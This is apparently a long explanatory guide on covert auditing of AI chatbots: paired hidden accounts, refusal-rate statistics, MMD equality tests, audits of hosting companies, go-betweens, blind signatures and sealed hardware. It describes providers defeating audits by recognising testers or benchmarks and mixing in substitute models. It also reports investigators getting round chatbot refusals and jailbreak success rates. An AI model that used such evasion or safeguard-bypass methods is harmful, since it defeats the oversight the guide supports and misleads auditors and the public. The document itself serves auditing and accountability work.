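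The terms also forbid separate hardware, priority queues and unusually small batches for the benchmark. Providers can't substitute another model or change the quantization, which is the precision used to store the model's numbers. They may use any speed feature that all their customers can get on the same terms. They must confirm which version they are running if asked.

If the accounts get materially different results from identical requests, Artificial Analysis investigates before drawing conclusions. It can then withhold the figures, or retest from a standard account and publish those results. It can also remove the provider from one or all of its rankings, and announce that the provider gave it unrepresentative performance.

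These penalties matter to a company that wants to be in the rankings. The reporter has no such leverage, since OpenAI doesn't need to appear in her article. Artificial Analysis doesn't say how often its checks have found a mismatch, so it's hard to judge how well the terms work.

Artificial Analysis also has to send the same requests from its known and anonymous accounts to compare them fairly, so a provider might link the two by searching its logs for matching text. The anonymous account still deters providers from favouring the known one, because they would have to find every hidden account to be sure of avoiding detection.

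### A newsroom test without a persona

Journalists can sometimes test chatbots without inventing a persona. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test that the American public broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard staff entered the 30 questions by hand into the six chatbots most used in the United States.

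On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The only pretence was in the leading questions, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

NPR also tested the AI summaries that appear above search results. Google's products did well, but company spokesperson Davis Thompson objected to the method. He said many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and didn't represent normal use.

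A rare bad answer reaches fewer people but is just as bad. Still, the objection would be more damaging to the reporter, who wrote her forty messages as an invented fifteen-year-old. She could partly answer it by basing the messages on conversations with real teenagers or advice from clinicians.

Thompson also said some of the responses had already been updated. At Microsoft, the failed queries NPR had shared no longer produced an AI summary. These patches may have helped users, but NPR doesn't report whether the answers to similar questions also changed.

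### What testers lose by staying hidden

A tester who invents an identity may breach the service's terms. OpenAI made a similar complaint about The New York Times's prompts and could make it about the reporter's, apart from any legal exposure. If OpenAI asks for a passport, the reporter can't provide one for the fictional teenager, so she has to abandon the account or attach her real name to it.

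GAO was fortunate that its suspension came late. If the reporter arranged her forty messages so that the teenager's distress grew more serious, and OpenAI closed the account after the 25th, she would have no answers to the 15 that matter most. She could report that a safeguard had eventually worked, but she couldn't say how the chatbot would have replied to a child in immediate danger.

Covert testers also have trouble explaining what they find. GAO never learned why parts of its chat history had disappeared, though an engineer at the company could probably have found out quickly. Steel and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 38% of runs on the ChatGPT app, compared with 62% on the API. They couldn't tell whether the app's extra safeguards or its model caused the difference, because the app was mostly running a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API.

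GAO's tests are also hard to replicate. GAO had good reason to withhold its prompts, since publishing them would help attackers, but other researchers can't run the same test without them. Even with the prompts, they would struggle to reproduce an investigator's improvised replies. The products have also changed. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026. The four tests together took less than 48 hours, but the results weren't public until November.

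One success per chatbot proves that the safeguards can fail, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. Even a method that works only one time in 20 may work on the first try. The four results together are stronger evidence. If each test had a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 5% of the time (0.47<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.05). A success rate well below half is therefore unlikely for investigators like GAO's if the four chatbots are about equally vulnerable, though the Canadian results suggest that they may not be.

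### When is it right to deceive?

Journalists were arguing about undercover work long before chatbots existed. In the late 1970s, the Chicago Sun-Times secretly ran a bar called the Mirage and caught city inspectors taking bribes. The Pulitzer Prize board denied the resulting series an award after some members objected to the deception. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American body, tells reporters in its code of ethics to avoid undercover methods unless open ones won't produce information vital to the public.

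The reporter has a good case under that rule. If she told OpenAI about the test, the company could prepare for it, and she has no other way to see how the chatbot responds to a child without putting a real child at risk. The case for a false identity would have been weaker in NPR's test, because an adult can ask about a news story without pretending to be someone else.

Lying to a chatbot can do harm, because people sometimes read the conversations and may act on them. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. A fictional attacker could waste police time, and a fictional child in danger could distract staff from a real one. A tester has to weigh that risk before she starts, and an automated test with thousands of alarming conversations is harder to justify than one with forty messages.

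A tester can also limit the deception to what the test needs. If she has to pose as a teenager with the chatbot, she can still tell OpenAI's press office who she is when she asks for comment. GAO did this, hiding its identity from the companies during the tests and then giving them a chance to respond.

### Do only covert tests show what ordinary users get?

Supporters of covert testing can answer most of these objections by arguing that only covert testing shows what ordinary users get. The difference between ChatGPT's app and its API is good evidence for part of this claim, since a tester with only an API key would have missed the model that most app users were getting.

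But Steel and colleagues discovered this by using the ordinary app, without needing secrecy. Testers need secrecy when a developer might treat them differently if it knew who they were, and even then they can do what Artificial Analysis does and hide only their accounts.

Testers with ordinary accounts also don't necessarily behave like ordinary users. GAO's investigators spent hours getting around refusals, which few customers would do. That suited their question, because a person planning an attack would also lie and keep trying. But if the reporter rewrites her messages until the chatbot says something terrible, she will learn what a very persistent teenager could get it to say. To find out what most teenagers in distress would see, she has to write the messages before she sees any replies, send them as planned and report the good replies along with the bad.

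## How can an outsider tell whether two accounts get the same model?

A reporter can open a second account that nobody can easily trace to her, send the same messages from both accounts and compare the answers. Because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, she has to check whether the accounts' answers differ more than chance would explain. If they do, something about the accounts is changing the answers. She learns much less if they don't, because the developer may have recognised both accounts.

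### Running a paired test

Ideally, the two accounts differ only in whether the developer knows who owns them. They need to have the same plan, country, stated age and settings, and no memory of earlier chats. Grok's moderation, for example, depends on the type of account.

The tester writes all the messages in advance and puts them in random order. She sends each one from both accounts within a few minutes, in a new conversation, and tosses a coin to decide which account goes first. Close timing matters because if she used the known account on Monday and the hidden one on Tuesday, an ordinary update on Monday night could look like special treatment. A colleague who can't see which account an answer came from should decide which answers count as refusals.

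Suppose she sends the same 200 requests for extreme dieting advice from both accounts. The known account gets 180 refusals and the hidden one 160. Both are refused on 155 requests, and neither is refused on 15. On the remaining 30, only the known account is refused 25 times and only the hidden one 5 times. If both accounts had the same model, each of those 30 differences would be equally likely to go either way. A split of 25 to 5 or worse would then happen about once in 3,000 such tests, so chance is a poor explanation.

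This result shows that the two accounts differ, but not that the reporter's name is the reason. Companies often try out a change on a random share of their users, and one of her accounts could be in such a trial. More accounts would help. If she had three known and three hidden accounts, a random trial would give the three known accounts the most refusals only one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three accounts from six.

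### How many prompts does it take?

The number of prompts depends mostly on the size of the difference she wants to detect. A standard formula for comparing two refusal rates, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, gives the number needed from each account:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when both accounts get the same model (5% significance). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power).

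| Refusal rates to tell apart | Prompts per account |
|---|---|
| 90% and 65% | about 40 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 88% | about 3,800 |
| 90% and 89% | about 14,700 |

The reporter's forty messages would reveal only a very large difference. If the true rates were 90% and 80%, she would have about a one-in-four chance of noticing. She could send each message five times to get 200 answers, but her result would apply only to those forty messages, not to teenagers' questions in general.

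The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Sending the same prompts from both accounts often reduces the number of prompts needed, because a request that almost any model would refuse gets refused on both accounts and adds no noise. But the developer can then search its logs for the matching text. The reporter could instead write 400 similar requests and randomly assign 200 to each account. She would lose the benefit of identical prompts, but the accounts would be harder to link.

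Finding a one-point difference takes so many prompts that she would need a script, and the traffic itself might then give the test away.

### Comparing whole answers

A developer could give a known tester kinder or more accurate answers without changing how often the model refuses. To catch this, the reporter has to compare the answers themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a way to do this for language models without judging whether any answer is good. They collect answers from two sources and test whether both sets could have come from the same model, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

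MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

In the reporter's case, P is the range of answers the known account might get, and Q is the corresponding range for the hidden account. The letters x and x′ stand for two answers from the known account, and y and y′ for two from the hidden account. The function k scores how similar two answers are, and E means the average. The formula adds the average similarity within one account to that within the other, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the accounts. If both accounts get the same model, answers from different accounts should be as similar as answers from the same account, and the result should be close to zero.

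Gao and colleagues got the best results from a similarity score that counts the positions at which two answers have the same piece of text. Suppose the known account gets "Please call a helpline" and "Please call a doctor", while the hidden one gets "Please talk to someone" and "Please talk to friends". Each account's two answers match in three of four positions, for a score of 0.75. Answers from different accounts match only on "Please", for a score of 0.25. The MMD is 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.

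To find out whether that is large, she can randomly split all the answers into two groups and calculate the MMD again. After perhaps 1,000 such shuffles, she counts how many produced a value at least as large as the real one. If fewer than 5% did, the difference is significant at the usual level. Four answers are too few for this test because they can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, one of which is the real grouping.

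Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely (quantization) or adding a hidden pattern to its text (a watermark). With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was even better at telling entirely different models apart, and was less reliable mainly on closely related ones, such as two sizes of Meta's Llama.

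The MMD doesn't show which account got the better answers or whether a user would care about the difference, so the reporter would still have to read the answers. When Gao and colleagues compared the MMD with scores on a programming test, a larger MMD tended to go with a larger gap in accuracy, but the relationship was moderate.

### What audits of hosting companies have found

Researchers have mostly used these tests on companies that host other firms' models. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open model such as Llama, run it and use its answers as a reference. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 endpoints from nine hosting companies against Meta's published Llama models and found that 11 differed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose this connection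 and say that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

The ranking company Artificial Analysis measures accuracy instead of wording. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), published in November, covers 103 endpoints for six open models, and 24 of them scored statistically below a reference copy that the company ran itself. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes three sets of tasks: 500 that require the model to use software tools, 250 hard academic questions and 25 questions about long documents. The company repeats each set between 3 and 25 times and scores each endpoint as a percentage of the reference, with a 95% confidence interval. An endpoint is "below reference" only if its whole interval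 is under 100%. If all 103 endpoints had matched the reference exactly, only two or three would have received that label by chance.

Most of the causes Artificial Analysis found look like cost-cutting or bugs. Some companies cut off answers before the model had finished reasoning. One endpoint for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 limited answer length so tightly that it scored 7.6% on the academic questions, against 63.6% for the reference. Other companies returned tool instructions in the wrong format. All 22 endpoints for one DeepSeek model matched the reference, so hosting a model cheaply doesn't have to make it worse.

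These findings show that customers often get something different from what they expect, but not that anyone singled out testers. The index could also understate the problem, because a hosting company that recognised the benchmark and favoured it would score too well.

Some resellers have served a different model from the one they advertised. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5, but its answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which sell access to several developers' models through one account. It also found undisclosed substitutions, along with billing errors.

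In one part of that study, the researchers told the model a preference early in a 25-turn conversation, changed it halfway through and asked about it at the end, to see whether the gateway had quietly dropped part of the conversation. This matters for the reporter's test too, because a teenager may mention something alarming early in a long conversation, and comparing single answers would not show whether a service had dropped it.

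### How a provider can defeat these tests

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a provider tries to avoid detection. The provider could recognise questions from a published benchmark and send only those to the genuine model, or it could use the genuine model for most answers and a substitute for the rest. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers from a large Llama model with answers from a quantized version, the MMD test did no better than chance.

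The formula explains why mixing works so well. If a provider uses a substitute model R for a fraction ε of its answers, the mixture is Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, and the discrepancy shrinks with the square of that fraction:

MMD(P, Q) = ε² × MMD(P, R)

If the provider replaces 20% of answers, the measured discrepancy is only 4% of what it would be if the provider had replaced all of them. Comparing refusal rates has the same problem. If a developer changed the refusal rate by ten points on only a fifth of the reporter's messages, the reporter would see a two-point difference and need about 3,800 prompts per account to detect it, instead of 200.

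Newer tests do better against mixing. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test that tries to detect a mixture, identify the substitute model and estimate its share. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report detecting 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, while keeping false alarms within their limit on 26 honest endpoints. But part of their method requires the auditor to run a copy of the model on their own computer to score the answers.

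The tests can also wrongly flag honest companies. Cai and colleagues set several services to choose the most likely next word every time, which should remove most of the randomness. Across 100 prompts, the answers still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

Hidden instructions cause a similar problem. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added such instructions to unaltered models, and the MMD test wrongly reported a substitution 67% of the time. They built a test for agents (AI systems that use software tools) based on which tools the model chooses instead of what it writes. For example, they ask a model to send an email and offer it equivalent tools for Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and extra instructions rarely change them. With 20 such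 tasks and 50 attempts at each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, and its false-alarm rate under hidden instructions was 7%.

That makes the agent test better for identifying the model, but worse for the reporter's purpose. If OpenAI added a hidden instruction to her account telling the model to take extra care with teenagers, she would want to know, even though the underlying model was the same and *AgentProv* would count detecting the change as a false alarm.

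Token counts may be an easier clue to get. An API usually reports the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in a prompt. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) compared the counts for an anonymous model called Ox Alpha with those for GLM-5.3. Ox Alpha's count was exactly 75 tokens higher on short and long texts in English and Chinese, which suggested that both models split text the same way and that Ox Alpha was also getting a fixed hidden instruction. Its developer later revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. A similar constant difference between the reporter's two API accounts on identical prompts could mean that one was getting extra instructions. But the developer supplies the count, so it could easily subtract the extra tokens.

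### What changes when the model is closed

Nobody outside OpenAI can download the model behind ChatGPT and run a reference copy. A test of a reseller can use the official API as the reference instead. *KBF* (2026) does this by asking obscure factual questions that some models can answer and others can't. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. But this method assumes that the official API serves the model it claims to, which is what the reporter wants to check.

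Her hidden account therefore has to serve as the reference. Comparing the two accounts can show whether she gets the same service as an apparently ordinary customer, but not whether either account gets the model OpenAI advertises. If OpenAI gave everyone a cheaper model, her two accounts would still match. Proving which model ran would require other evidence, such as a report from hardware that can verify the software running on it.

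### What "manipulation-proof" means

Researchers have separately studied what an auditor can guarantee when the company adapts to the audit. Most of this work concerns simpler systems that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced the "manipulation-proof" audit, but its guarantee is weaker than the name suggests.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, explain the set-up. The company answers the auditor's questions honestly, then may switch to another model afterwards. The new model has to give the same answers to the questions already asked, because the auditor could ask them again. The audit is manipulation-proof if no permitted switch can change the result by much:

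max |μ(h) − μ(h′)| < ε

Here μ is the property under test, such as the gap between approval rates for men and women. The letters h and h′ stand for any two models of the declared type that fit all the recorded answers, and ε is the largest change the auditor will accept.

This guarantee holds only if a model's answers to some questions limit its possible answers to others. For example, a very simple model may have to treat similar applicants alike. But Godinot and colleagues prove that if a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no method of choosing questions beats picking them at random.

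Even if the auditor chooses its questions at random, the company has plenty of room to manipulate the remaining decisions. Suppose there are 500 male and 500 female applicants, and the auditor checks 50 of each and finds equal approval rates. The company could then approve all the remaining men and reject all the remaining women, creating an overall gap of 90 percentage points without changing any of the 100 answers it gave the auditor. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) likewise finds that every case the auditor leaves out is an opportunity for later manipulation. A chatbot can receive a practically unlimited number of messages, so forty fixed ones would constrain its behavior very little.

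### Why the auditor needs something the company doesn't know

The company may also give false answers during the audit, which is closer to the reporter's worry. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that an auditor needs some idea of what honest answers would look like, such as cases where she already knows the right answer. She can then check whether the company's answers are both fair and believable.

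The auditor also has to keep that knowledge private. If the company knows which answers she would believe, it can choose a set of answers that is both believable and fair, then keep treating its users as before. The proof assumes that such a set exists, since otherwise the auditor would know the company was unfair without asking it anything.

A second source of answers can provide this private knowledge. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers an auditor who can see only the interface the company provides for audits. If the company manipulates more than a certain share of its answers on that interface, the auditor can't distinguish it from an honest company, however many questions she asks. This result is the best theoretical argument for the hidden account, because the reporter might learn nothing from sending a thousand more messages through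 the known one.

Hiding which questions matter also helps, because a company can pass a small, known test by changing very few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 400 questions divided equally between two groups. To hide one percentage point of unfairness, the company has to change only two answers (0.01 × 200).

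Under one proposal, the company first commits to answers for many more questions than the auditor will check. The auditor then picks some at random and retrieves the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning which ones she picked. To be confident of passing, a company that wanted to cheat would have to change answers throughout the larger set.

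Some of the auditor's questions are canaries, meaning questions whose genuine answers she already knows. If the company changes even one of those answers, she catches it. With k canaries, the chance is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)<sup>k</sup>

where m/n is the share of answers the company has changed and q is the chance that it fails to recognise a canary. In one experiment with criminal-justice data, the company had to change 39 answers to hide half the racial disparity in an ordinary audit, but 156 under the new method. With 20 canaries and q at 0.8, the chance of catching it rose from 37% to 60%. The method did much less when one group was small. In a test on hate-speech data, even 50 canaries caught the company less than 3% of the time.

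A covert tester can't use the full method, because the company has to know about the audit and take part in it. But Godinot and colleagues suggest that an auditor could get the genuine answers for her canaries from the company's public API. The reporter could collect answers through her hidden account instead, then mix the same questions in with many others when she tests openly. Since a chatbot's answers vary, she would have to compare several answers to each question instead of looking for one that had changed.

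### If the developer recognises both accounts

All of these methods require at least one account that the developer hasn't recognised as the tester's. If OpenAI identifies both of the reporter's accounts and gives them the same careful answers, their refusal rates will match and the MMD will be close to zero. Sending 14,700 prompts instead of 200 would only make the misleading result look more precise.

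The developer might recognise the hidden account partway through the test. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could use the genuine model more often once the traffic starts to look like an audit, so the reporter should check whether the accounts differed more at the beginning than at the end.

Using several hidden accounts would make it less likely that the developer recognises them all. If it had a 50% chance of spotting each of four accounts, and spotting one didn't help it find the others, it would have a 94% chance of missing at least one. But if all four sent the same forty messages, finding one could lead the developer to the rest, so different people would have to run the accounts, with their own devices, payment cards and wording.

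A paired test also can't detect a change that depends on the topic of a request rather than the person asking. Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 applied to anyone who asked for certain help with AI development, so a known account and a hidden one would both have received the weakened answers.

If the reporter finds a clear difference, she can publish it and ask OpenAI to explain. If she finds none, she can say only that her two accounts got similar answers, because she doesn't know whether OpenAI thought the second one belonged to an ordinary customer.

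## Can a go-between hide the tester from the developer?

Instead of opening a hidden account, the reporter could send her messages through a go-between, an organisation or technical system that passes a tester's requests to the developer without passing on her identity. A go-between can usually keep her name from the developer, but it knows her name itself, and in most arrangements the developer can still read her forty messages.

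Two of the options use cryptography. One is a blind-signed token, a kind of prepaid voucher that its issuer can't trace. The other is sealed hardware, a computer whose owner can't read its memory.

| Arrangement | Who learns her name | Who sees her prompts | Whom she has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Zero data retention | Developer | Developer's systems, while they answer | Developer, to delete them |
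| Cloud company that runs the model | Cloud company, and perhaps the developer | Cloud company | Cloud company, not to pass them on |
| Routing service | Routing service | Routing service and developer | Routing service |
| University or regulator that vouches for her | That body | Developer, and the body if it relays them | That body |
| Blind-signed tokens | Issuer, which can't tell how she spends them | Developer | A relay, to hide her network address |
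| Sealed hardware | Developer, in the trials so far | Only the tester | Chip maker, cloud company and whoever checks the code |

Most of these arrangements work only through the API. To find out what teenagers see in the ChatGPT app, the reporter would still need someone with an account to type in the messages.

### Zero data retention

Zero data retention keeps a customer's prompts and answers out of the developer's logs without a go-between. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also promises that its staff can't review those prompts and answers.

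Zero data retention has exceptions. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images and has people check them. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for some models from a particular customer if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It must first warn the customer in writing, and may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. A team testing for dangerous biology could lose the protection this way.

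Zero data retention doesn't prevent selective serving. OpenAI could attach a stricter filter to the newspaper's API key without storing a single prompt.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule means it doesn't normally offer the no-retention setting for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the matching Mythos models on every platform. Some customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for "their own internal business applications", which might not include a newspaper's investigation.

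Anthropic and OpenAI are both developing a compromise in which the customer holds the log. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's version, in which the customer can store the log in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still scan the log, but send any warnings to the customer's staff. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a similar system in which OpenAI's staff would see only the category and severity of an alert.

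This would protect a tester's questions better than a promise to delete them. But the developer would still know the customer's name, and a run of severe self-harm alerts from a newspaper's account could suggest a test. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and a freelance journalist has much less bargaining power than they do.

### Buying the model from a cloud company

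Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through its Bedrock service. According to Anthropic, Bedrock runs entirely on infrastructure that AWS controls. Anthropic would probably need AWS's help to give the reporter special answers there.

Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, anyone who uses Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 has to let AWS keep the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and review them. AWS doesn't share them with Anthropic. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags for OpenAI's closed models, also for up to 30 days, and doesn't share it with OpenAI.

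A classifier could well flag the reporter's forty messages. AWS might then email her to ask what she is doing, and it can suspend her account if she doesn't reply. She would have to explain herself to AWS, but not to OpenAI.

These terms have already changed once. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS required customers to let it share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, which also required human review. A tester who chose Bedrock that month to keep her questions from Anthropic would have had to agree to this sharing. AWS has since stopped it, even for customers who still have the setting for it switched on.

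AWS may also give the developer information about the customer. Anthropic requires first-time Bedrock customers to describe their intended use, according to AWS documentation quoted in Classmethod's *Bedrock で Anthropic にユースケースを送信する方法を教えてください*, a Japanese guide to the use-case form. AWS's service terms have allowed it to tell a developer how a customer uses the developer's model, excluding the customer's content. Anthropic could therefore learn that a newspaper is using Claude without seeing its prompts.

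Testers can also easily buy the wrong product, because Claude Platform on AWS sounds like Bedrock and customers sign up through the same AWS console. But Anthropic processes the prompts itself, outside AWS, according to *Claude Platform on AWS*. Signing up also creates an Anthropic account with the owner's email address and the organisation's name.

The terms for Google Cloud are contradictory. In August 2026, Google Cloud told customers that they had to share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic has said that retained data stays in Google Cloud. A tester who needs to keep her prompts from Anthropic should ask both companies, before she sends any, to state in writing whether Anthropic will have access to them.

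Cloud companies aren't neutral, either. Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic. A tester who buys Gemini from Google Cloud has no go-between, because Google is both the cloud provider and the developer.

### Routing services and pooled accounts

A routing service such as OpenRouter passes requests from many customers to many developers. If the service uses its own account, the developer sees the service's name instead of the reporter's. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of companies that sell this as a privacy service. Customers buy credits, in some cases anonymously, and the service removes network addresses and other identifying details before forwarding the prompts.

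A reporter who uses a go-between service has to trust its privacy claims. The service could keep its own log of her messages, and a court could order it to hand that log over.

A go-between can also make the test results unreliable. Lin and colleagues found commercial gateways that secretly substituted other models, so OpenAI could reasonably blame the gateway for a bad answer. Before she publishes, the reporter should use OpenAI's own service to try to reproduce the answers she plans to quote. She should do this last, because it gives OpenAI another chance to recognise her.

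If other customers use the go-between for fraud, the developer may cut off everyone who shares its account. Businesses can reduce this risk by attaching an identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the rest. But the identifier also lets OpenAI see that a tester's messages all came from the same person.

Researchers have designed systems that require less trust in one company. In *SharedRequest* (2026), a user's request consists of a generic instruction and some private details, and she encrypts the details so that only the model's provider can read them. An intermediary groups requests with similar instructions, adds decoys, shuffles everything and sends it to the provider, which can't tell whose details it is reading. The users share the cost of the decoys.

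*Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) instead describes a system that uses a mix network, a chain of relays that shuffle messages from many people. The system spreads the model's work over several servers so that no single server can match a question to its answer. To offer this, a developer would have to change how it runs its model, whereas a routing service works with almost any model today.

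### A university or regulator that vouches for testers

A university or public body could check a tester's identity and purpose, then assure the developer that she is genuine without naming her. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act sets up a vouching system for researchers who study very large online platforms and search engines. That system covers data the platforms hold, and wasn't designed to hide the researchers or to test AI models.

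A researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. She has to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data safe. She also has to explain why she needs the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to children, and promise to publish her results free of charge.

If the coordinator in the country where the platform is based approves her, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. The only grounds are that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create a serious security problem or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform has to suggest an alternative, and the coordinator decides.

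The platform therefore can't choose who studies it or reject a study because it dislikes the question. It can still resist giving researchers access, so the system needs penalties. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

A similar body for AI could withhold the researcher's name from the developer and give her a credential to show instead. But the reporter couldn't become a vetted researcher under Article 40 on her own, because she works for a newspaper. She would have to join a university's project, or the AI body would have to admit journalists.

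If only vetted testers have a credential, the developer can tell when a test is under way. OpenAI wouldn't know which tester was writing, but it could give all of them better answers than it gives the public. Preventing this means mixing testers' requests with those of ordinary customers, but then the developer can't exempt testers from its usual suspensions.

### How a blind signature works

The vouching body would normally know which credential it gave to whom. A blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s, lets it sign a token without seeing it. The usual comparison is to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that has carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the document.

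Suppose a university vets the reporter and OpenAI has agreed to accept tokens that the university signs. The calculation uses remainders after division by 33, the modulus. The university publishes the modulus and an exponent of 3, and keeps a second exponent, 7, secret.

1. The reporter's computer picks a token, 4, and a secret blinding factor, 2. It calculates 4 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 32 and sends only the 32 to the university.
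2. The university checks who she is and signs the 32 by raising it to the 7th power. The remainder after dividing by 33 happens to be 32 again, so it sends back 32.
3. Her computer removes the blinding factor by dividing by 2. With remainders, this means multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34, which leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 32 × 17 = 544, which leaves 16.
4. She sends OpenAI the token 4 and the signature 16. OpenAI raises 16 to the public exponent, 3, and gets 4,096. The remainder is 4, which matches the token, so the signature is valid.

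The signature is the same one the university would have produced by signing the 4 directly, since 4<sup>7</sup> = 16,384 also leaves a remainder of 16. In general, for a token m, blinding factor r, modulus n, public exponent e and private exponent d,

(m × r<sup>e</sup>)<sup>d</sup> = m<sup>d</sup> × r (modulo n)

so removing r leaves m<sup>d</sup>, an ordinary signature on the token.

The university saw neither the 4 nor the 16. It can't work backwards from the 32, because other tokens could have produced it. For example, a token of 2 with a blinding factor of 25 gives 32. Even if OpenAI later showed the university the spent token, the university couldn't tell which of its testers had used it.

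Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anybody can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret exponent. The developer also keeps a list of spent tokens so that nobody can use one twice.

Timing can still reveal who the reporter is. If she is the only person to collect a token on Tuesday and OpenAI receives only one that evening, the university and OpenAI could together guess that the token was hers. She should collect her tokens well in advance, when many other people are collecting theirs. She also needs a relay to hide her network address, and a separate token for each conversation so that the tokens themselves don't link her conversations.

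### What the prompts still give away

None of this hides the text of the prompts. Pham and colleagues measured how often a developer could identify people from that text alone. They took more than 175,000 real conversations and treated the most recent quarter as anonymous. An AI model turned each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its content, and the researchers matched each anonymous list to the most similar list from a known user.

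This attack correctly identified at least one conversation for about 50–75% of the coding-assistant users already known to the attacker, and for up to 10% of known users in general ChatGPT-style conversations. Random guessing would have done so for at most 5% and 1%, respectively. The researchers set the threshold so that no more than 10% of people the attacker had never seen were wrongly matched to someone.

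The coding result is a rough estimate because it comes from only about 30 known users. With the 10% false-match rate, an attacker working with general conversations could accuse at least as many people wrongly as correctly if a routing service had as many unknown users as known ones.

The researchers tried rewriting the prompts with one tool that changes the writing style and another that replaces names and removes habits such as emoji. Both left most of the risk in place, partly because a single recognisable conversation is enough to identify someone. Matching was harder when the reference conversations were older, so a tester who hasn't used her own account for months is somewhat safer.

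The reporter has an advantage because she is writing as a fifteen-year-old, not as herself. But OpenAI doesn't need her name to spoil the test. Pham and colleagues could also group anonymous conversations by author much better than chance. If OpenAI noticed forty similar messages about distress arriving through a routing service, it could improve its answers to them without finding out who sent them.

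Pooled access is therefore better at protecting testers from retaliation than at protecting their tests.

### Sealed hardware

A tester can also keep the questions from the developer by using a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave. This is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory with keys that even the owner can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without revealing the questions to Google or the model's weights to the testers.

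The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages, and publishes certificates that let outsiders check the signatures. When the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report listing the hashes, and both sides compare them with the ones they expect. Each side also sends a fresh random number that the chip must include in the report, so nobody can reuse an old report.

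If everything matches, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test only after both sides have approved the code, and it releases only the results they agreed on. The memory key disappears when the enclave shuts down.

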